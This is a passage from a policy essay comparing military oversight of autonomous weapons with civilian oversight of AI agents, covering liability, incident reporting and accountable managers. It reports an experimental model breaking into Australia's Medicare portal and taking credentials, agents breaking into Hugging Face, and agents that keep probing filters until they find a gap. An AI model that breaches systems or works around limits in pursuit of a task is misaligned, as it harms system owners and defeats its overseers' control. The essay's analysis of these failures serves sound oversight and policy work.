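In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault, such as the one against the hospital. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, so claimants depend on each country's rules of proof. They may have lost less than it seems, because Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which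 gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop and say no more about it. The nurse's click might therefore have put the woman's claim outside the directive.

The product liability rules also have gaps. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination and lost salary don't qualify on their own, so one of the bank's rejected applicants would have to rely on equality law. An online shop whose agent deletes its business records isn't covered either, and would have to rely on its contracts. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

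Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule resembles the Geneva sentence about machines, but a claimant can rely on it in a lawsuit. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that another party was more at fault, so the law doesn't decide how to divide the blame among them.

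### An agent in the Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows what happens when rules about who must answer are missing. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model, which lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

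Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
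| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and it then waited another 29 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He added that staff had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

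OpenAI later revised at least one statement in the email. The email said the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. Ten days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and gave a fuller account that included the model's access to credentials. The difference may only reflect what its investigators had learned in between, but it shows a weakness in Kwon's explanation, since the month of waiting hadn't produced an accurate first report.

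Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, rather than OpenAI, told the public about the breaches at a press conference in late September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the inquiry and sent Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon is senior enough to speak for the company and apologised without reservation. But there is no public account of who approved the training run, who was supposed to be watching it or who decided to wait.

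Legal consequences look unlikely. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no existing law. Some Australian experts disagree and have called for a prosecution, though a prosecutor would have the usual problem of proving that a person intended the break-in.

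The government wants to close this gap. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review, including one to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The proposal resembles command responsibility without the knowledge requirement. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anybody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing, which is the hardest thing to prove when the company took almost two months to find out. However, the company would be liable, rather than an individual as under command responsibility.

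### Who has to report, and how soon?

At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that telling Australia about such a breach was up to them, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty. The review recommends that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation sets no rule and no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

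Rules elsewhere are further along.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Military commanders, about breaches of IHL | The competent authorities | None |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
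| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state | 72 hours |

The civilian deadlines are stricter than any in the military column, and OpenAI, which took 29 days, would have missed all of them. But they generally run from when a company learns of an incident or can reasonably suspect one, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Companies therefore need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report. Otherwise, those that monitor less will have fewer incidents to report. OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, and Kwon said this had let it report a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

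Most of the civilian rules also apply only to serious harm. The Medicare breach, which Albanese called minor in its direct effects, would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, where the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and prompt reporting usually protects them from penalties if the mistake wasn't deliberate. Australia is expected to offer companies some protection for timely reports, according to Head Topics.

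Armed forces have a longer tradition of investigating incidents, but they mostly investigate themselves. The GGE on LAWS draft says states must have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, but doesn't mention any role for outsiders. The AI Act similarly leaves the first investigation of a serious incident to the provider, though the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later findings. An independent body like the NTSB would be better for the worst cases, since it could examine every company involved.

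Any investigator needs records. The article on The Cove suggests that after a strike based on an AI recommendation, a unit should record which model was used, the model's confidence level, what people did to verify the recommendation and whether there were doubts about the model's training data. A hospital could keep the same record for each patient an agent ranks. In the woman's case, it would show whether the nurse had any information besides the agent's score, and so whether it was fair to blame the nurse.

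### A civilian chain of command

Naming a responsible company settles who pays, but people have to notice warnings and stop training runs. A civilian equivalent of the chain of command would therefore need a named person at each company with that duty.

After the financial crisis, British regulators began requiring banks to name a senior manager responsible for each important area. That manager can be penalized personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. A supplier had built and run much of the system, but TSB's chief information officer was responsible for making sure the supplier was ready. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined him £81,620 for not supervising the outsourcing properly.

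In the hospital example, the model developer would name somebody who can halt a training run or withdraw a model and who must report incidents. The software firm would name somebody who can refuse to release an update. The hospital would name a senior doctor who can switch the agent off and who has enough staff to keep the department running without it. The nurse would answer for her own decision about the patient, if she had the time and information to make one, but not for the agent's error rate or the number of patients on her list.

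A senior doctor given the title but no budget would only replace someone more junior as the crumple zone, the person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. The elements of command responsibility would help protect her. Before penalising her, a regulator should have to show that she could in practice have switched the agent off, that she knew or had reason to know about the problem, and that she failed to take reasonable steps. If the hospital had refused her the staff to do without the agent, the regulator should pursue whoever refused.

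These people also have to be able to reach each other. A general can order a colonel to report, but the hospital has no such power over the model developer, so contracts or the law would have to require each to warn the other. Their names and a telephone number that somebody answers at night should be on file before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's warning about Medicare arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read it until the following afternoon.

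## Where does the comparison with weapons break down?

Hospitals, banks and shops lack an army's chain of command, and they differ from armies in many other ways. Some of these differences make oversight harder in civilian life and others make it easier. One removes what many people consider the best reason for insisting on a human decision.

### Mistakes that people can count and correct

In the 2003 Iraq war, two of the eleven American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to show how often the system would make that mistake, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The online shop's agent, by contrast, drafts 400 emails a week. If staff check 100 of them and find two with errors, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 7%, and ten weeks of similar results would narrow that range to about 1–3%.

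A business that can measure small mistakes this easily has little reason to approve every action, though it should still approve the few serious ones. It also has to watch for small harms that fall repeatedly on the same person. If most banks buy the same recruiting agent, they may all reject an applicant it undervalues. No single bank would notice the pattern, because finding it requires comparing results across banks.

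Nobody can undo a killing, but a bank can still invite a rejected applicant to an interview. Appeals and later checks are therefore safeguards in civilian life, which makes oversight easier, but they can also backfire. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest their children's accurate low grades and persuade fallible officials to raise them.

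The same could happen at the bank. Suppose 30 of its 570 rejections are wrong and 100 applicants appeal, ten of whom deserved an interview. Recruiters correct eight of those ten mistakes but also wrongly grant interviews to 15 of the other 90 applicants. Wrong decisions rise from 30 to 37. The appeals may still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary interview wastes half an hour while a wrong rejection can deprive someone of a job, but the bank should count both kinds of error. Military caution about irreversible acts still applies to some civilian acts, such as leaking a medical record.

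### No single law to check against

A Harpy crew can judge a planned attack against one body of law. But if the shop's owner tells an agent to "cut our delivery costs", the agent might cancel the insurance on parcels, send customers' addresses to a cheaper courier abroad or break a contract. Different laws govern each of these actions, and few reviewers know them all. A single legal review before use, like the one for a weapon, would therefore settle much less, especially because the agent has no normal expected use to review.

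The difficulty comes mainly from open-ended tasks. Credit, medicine and employment have detailed laws of their own, so a reviewer of the bank's recruiting agent knows fairly well what to check. Military systems vary too, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type don't always apply to another and that regulators should name the systems they mean. The law on targeting is also less settled in practice than in principle, as the judges' split over General Gotovina's shelling showed. The part of the military approach worth keeping is that somebody decides before use which rules apply, though this is harder when an agent's task is open-ended.

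### The user as overseer

The sailors who operate a Phalanx are trained to use it, can be punished for ignoring orders, and gain nothing when the gun fires. The user of an AI agent often sets its goal, checks its work and benefits from the result, with no superior to answer to. For example, a self-employed designer who has an agent prepare her tax return may not know enough tax law to spot an expense she can't claim, and if she does spot it, she saves money by leaving it in.

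Training might teach the user what she doesn't know, but it wouldn't change her incentive. The AI Act's rule on competent overseers is unlikely to help, because it covers only high-risk systems and people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers.

Armies' reliance on training and discipline is therefore a poor model for ordinary users, but their experience with confusing controls applies well. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes how the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Steering control had accidentally shifted from one station to another, and the crew became confused. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's fairly new touch-screen system had made the crew's errors more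 likely. According to a news report that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or introducing the system is known to have faced consequences. Professional sailors lost track of who was steering, so a shop assistant running three AI agents can also lose track of which one has the payment card.

The user does know what she wants, which gives her one advantage over a professional overseer. If an agent books the wrong hotel or deletes her files, she bears the loss, so she has good reason to be careful. She has much less reason to be careful when the loss falls on the tax office or her contacts. The law could let people oversee agents that affect only their own affairs, and require an independent check when an agent affects many other people.

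### Competitors, customers and secrets

The military case for letting machines act without waiting for a human is weaker in civilian life, because a regulator can make competing companies wait. The exception is a system that faces a real attacker, as a bank's network does. A regulator can apply a rule to everyone who sells in its market, wherever they are based, so it can also bind the foreign rivals that companies may worry about. Governments have the same worry about military AI, and Romansky (2025) writes in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* that some are unwilling to accept limits while their rivals stay free.

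A defence ministry chooses a weapon, writes the orders for its use and can withdraw it. A company that sells an agent to a million customers can attach instructions, but it can't order customers to follow them. Restrictions on use like those that weapons reviewers impose are therefore much less effective for such agents, and it becomes more important to settle in advance what each party must do.

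The company may have another kind of control, though. If it runs the agent on its own computers, it can see how customers use the agent, correct a fault for all of them overnight and cut off anyone who abuses it. An arms manufacturer usually can't do this once it has delivered a weapon. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to a supplier having this kind of power, and private customers may also dislike a supplier that watches their work. The company loses this power if it publishes the model's weights.

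Civilian oversight can be more open than weapons reviews, and this difference should help it most. Outsiders have to take weapons reviews largely on trust, but civilian regulators can require companies to publish test results and to show researchers their logs with customers' details removed. Companies won't always volunteer this, since they have trade secrets and reputations to protect. Testers should publish their methods and results but keep some questions secret, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model on them.

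### Agents that work around obstacles

A speaker in the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traced the horror of autonomous weapons to three sources: machines with their own ideas of whom to harm, the absence of people from the decision, and machines with too little knowledge to be accurate. The military failures on record mostly involve the last two. The Patriot computer that misidentified the Tornado was applying criteria that engineers had given it, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued their task by a route nobody had asked for.

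Error rates from past use are a poor guide to how well a barrier will hold against an agent that keeps trying to get past it. Suppose a filter blocks 499 of the 500 routes out of a test system. A faulty program that takes one route at random gets out 0.2% of the time. An agent that keeps trying new routes will eventually find the gap unless somebody stops it, whether or not it has wishes or intentions. This makes it more important to enforce limits outside the agent, and staff should treat each blocked attempt as a warning.

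For this problem, armies' experience with soldiers may be more useful than their experience with weapons. A soldier sent to find food may loot a village, and officers know they have to forbid looting, watch for it and punish it. Companies can also forbid an AI agent from doing something and watch for it, but punishment has no obvious equivalent, so they have to retrain the model or take away its permissions. Overseeing such an agent is harder than overseeing a weapon that merely malfunctions.

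### The dignity of the person targeted

If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, that would be a reason to use it, but many of its opponents would still object on grounds of human dignity.

Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out arguments against these weapons by Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Heyns argued that such a weapon treats its target as an object to be destroyed and leaves that person no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. He thought it also wronged the people in whose name it killed, because they gave up the chance to make a moral decision. Asaro argued that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgment. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners emphasise this kind of argument because better technology can't easily resolve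 such objections.

Critics doubt that the dignity argument singles out autonomous weapons. Someone under artillery fire can't plead with the gunner either. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (Davison, 2018) compares autonomous weapons to landmines, since the people who lay landmines don't know who will set them off. According to Sharkey, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could terrify civilians enough to violate their dignity, but denies that leaving the decision to a machine is demeaning in itself. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, that other weapons do too, and that campaigners shouldn't rely on this argument alone.

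Even so, the dignity argument has a practical consequence that the others lack. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) distinguishes five purposes of human control: safety, responsibility, dignity, consent and trust in institutions. If the purpose is safety, we should use evidence to decide where to put the person. If it is dignity, most accounts require a person to be the final link before a killing, even if that person makes the system less accurate.

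When an agent pays an invoice or repairs a web page, it has no human target, so the dignity argument for a final human link does not apply. Most other reasons for human involvement remain. DiNapoli quotes three law professors who list nine roles for a person in an automated decision. Protecting dignity is one, and the others include correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency and slowing it down. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* developed tracking and tracing from the case of weapons, but its account was meant to cover other machines too. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* applies that account to cars on grounds of safety and responsibility alone. But without the dignity argument, it is hard to justify keeping a reviewer who makes the results worse and serves no other purpose.

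Some campaigners think that the dignity objection to autonomous weapons also applies to other automated decisions. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) objects to reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. The group places autonomous weapons at "the severe end of the scale" of such harms, which implies that an unfair loan refusal belongs on the same scale. It concedes that automated decisions are not always a problem.

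The scale makes sense for decisions about people, but not for work on invoices and web pages. The public also seems to treat killing as special. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, and respondents' unease was concentrated on it. A survey can't settle the moral question, but this one suggests that few people object equally to every kind of automation.

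### What reason remains in hiring, credit and medicine?

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for a genuine human in the loop in all consequential decisions about people's rights and well-being. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects such a general right, at least against the state. He considers four possible grounds for it and finds none sufficient: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned consideration, and wider effects on society. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes under public pressure in 2018. People then found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

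Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the ordinary sense, a credit model is well calibrated if about ten in every hundred borrowers it rates as a 10% risk fail to repay. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and equality. He would keep machines out of morally charged judgments and out of decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, first published in 2021, Ben Green similarly asks how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

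The case for a human decision is weakest in **credit**, because a lender mainly wants to predict repayment and can later check whether it was right. The main complication is that the lender could use many different models, and *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that an applicant may get a loan under some rules but not others. If two models are equally accurate overall and only one rejects her, the lender can't honestly say accuracy required the rejection.

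The paper proposes that decision-makers first establish that a person is not an exception, taking more care where the possible harm is greater. A form for correcting mistakes might be enough for a small overdraft, but someone refused a mortgage should be able to reach a person who can change the decision. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some cases, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that the regulation gives no guidance on judging the quality of that intervention.

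People can contribute more in hiring, where the bank never learns how well rejected applicants would have done and managers may disagree about what makes a good colleague. A recruiter can also consider facts that the agent doesn't have. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) observes that fully automated decisions usually consider no further information about the person. A recruiter who reads that an applicant spent five years caring for his father can allow for that. If she sees only his score, she treats him as a number, just as the agent does, and her involvement does nothing for his dignity.

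In medicine, reading a scan is largely a question of accuracy, but deciding whether to end life support also depends on what the patient valued. Davidovic suggests that dignity may be a reason to keep humans in control of end-of-life decisions and the distribution of medical resources, even when a machine would be safe. This is probably the closest civilian equivalent to the argument about weapons.

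Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms aren't ready for the moral and emotional side of decisions about people, but also that people often review algorithms' output badly. A doctor should therefore make the decision herself, with the patient or family, and treat the machine's forecast as one piece of evidence rather than approve its recommendation. For more routine care, a patient can agree to let a machine decide, which the target of a weapon never can. People interviewed for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw advantages in the speed and accuracy of automated decisions but also a possible threat to dignity and autonomy, so giving patients the choice seems reasonable.

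### Is the military record too thin to teach anything?

One objection is that outsiders know too little about military oversight to learn from it. The best-documented shootdowns involve one system in one war. Accounts of Lavender contradict each other, the role of AI at Minab is unknown, and most weapons reviews are secret. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that discussing some military systems requires "educated guesswork". No army appears to have published a comparison of two ways of supervising an autonomous weapon in combat, so nobody can say how many deaths a given safeguard has prevented.

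This objection is good against any claim about how often military safeguards work, but weaker against claims about how they fail, because one well-investigated case can prove that a failure is possible. For example, the extra safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado's loss failed within two weeks. Unresolved disputes are evidence too. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what "human control" requires, so a legislator who borrows the phrase should expect similar arguments. Some of that disagreement is self-interested, though, since a government that wants to use these weapons has a reason to call a restrictive word unclear.

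Military failures are most useful as a list of things to test in civilian settings, where tests are cheaper and researchers can publish the results. Experiments with clinicians, for example, have found automation bias, which also occurred in Patriot crews. No comparable evidence shows that weapons reviews reduce harm, so civilian lawmakers should treat their benefit as plausible but unproven.

### Are the two fields merging?

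The opposite view is that the two fields have more in common than the comparison suggests. Romansky points out that private companies lead the development of AI, that armed forces buy much technology with both civilian and military uses, and that AI they built themselves would rely on the same techniques. She recommends looking to the AI Act for ideas on governing military AI, so lessons would also pass from civilian to military use. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* had already drawn on experience with civilian autonomous systems in 2018.

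DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks targeting is the Pentagon's only truly unique use of AI. Its personnel and finance offices may use AI much as the Treasury does. He also cites a 2024 White House memorandum that expected shared, multi-purpose AI to replace many single-purpose tools. An army's recruiters and the bank could then use agents built on the same model. If that model tends to misreport what it has done, that is a problem for the recruiters, the bank and any headquarters that uses the model to plan attacks. Evidence about how a model behaves is therefore useful in both military and civilian settings.

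People can use the same model in different situations. An officer choosing a target faces an enemy, is bound by the law of armed conflict, and makes a decision that nobody can reverse. None of this applies to a clerk who uses the model to check travel claims. The rules should therefore depend on what the system is used for rather than which institution owns it, and an exemption meant for targeting shouldn't cover checking travel claims.

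The table lists the differences and the lessons they affect.

| Difference in civilian life | Lesson it weakens | Lesson it leaves standing | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countless minor acts | Approve each act | Approve the few grave ones | Easier to measure, harder to watch |
| People can often undo the act | Rely on checks beforehand | Hold back what nobody can undo | Easier |
| No single law for open-ended tasks | Settle legality in one review | Decide before use which rules apply | Harder |
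| Users oversee their own agents | Rely on training and discipline | Design controls that don't confuse people | Harder, especially when others bear the loss |
| A competitor punishes delay, not an enemy | Let the machine act first | Automate defence against real attackers | Easier |
| A firm sells to the public | Control use through orders | Give each party clear duties | Harder to command, easier to correct if the firm runs the system |
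| Companies can publish tests and logs | Trust internal reviews | Keep some test questions secret | Easier, if the law requires publication |
| Agents may work around limits | Rely on past error rates | Enforce limits outside the agent | Harder |
| Most tasks have no human target | Make a person the final link, whatever the effect on accuracy | Let people make morally charged decisions | Easier |
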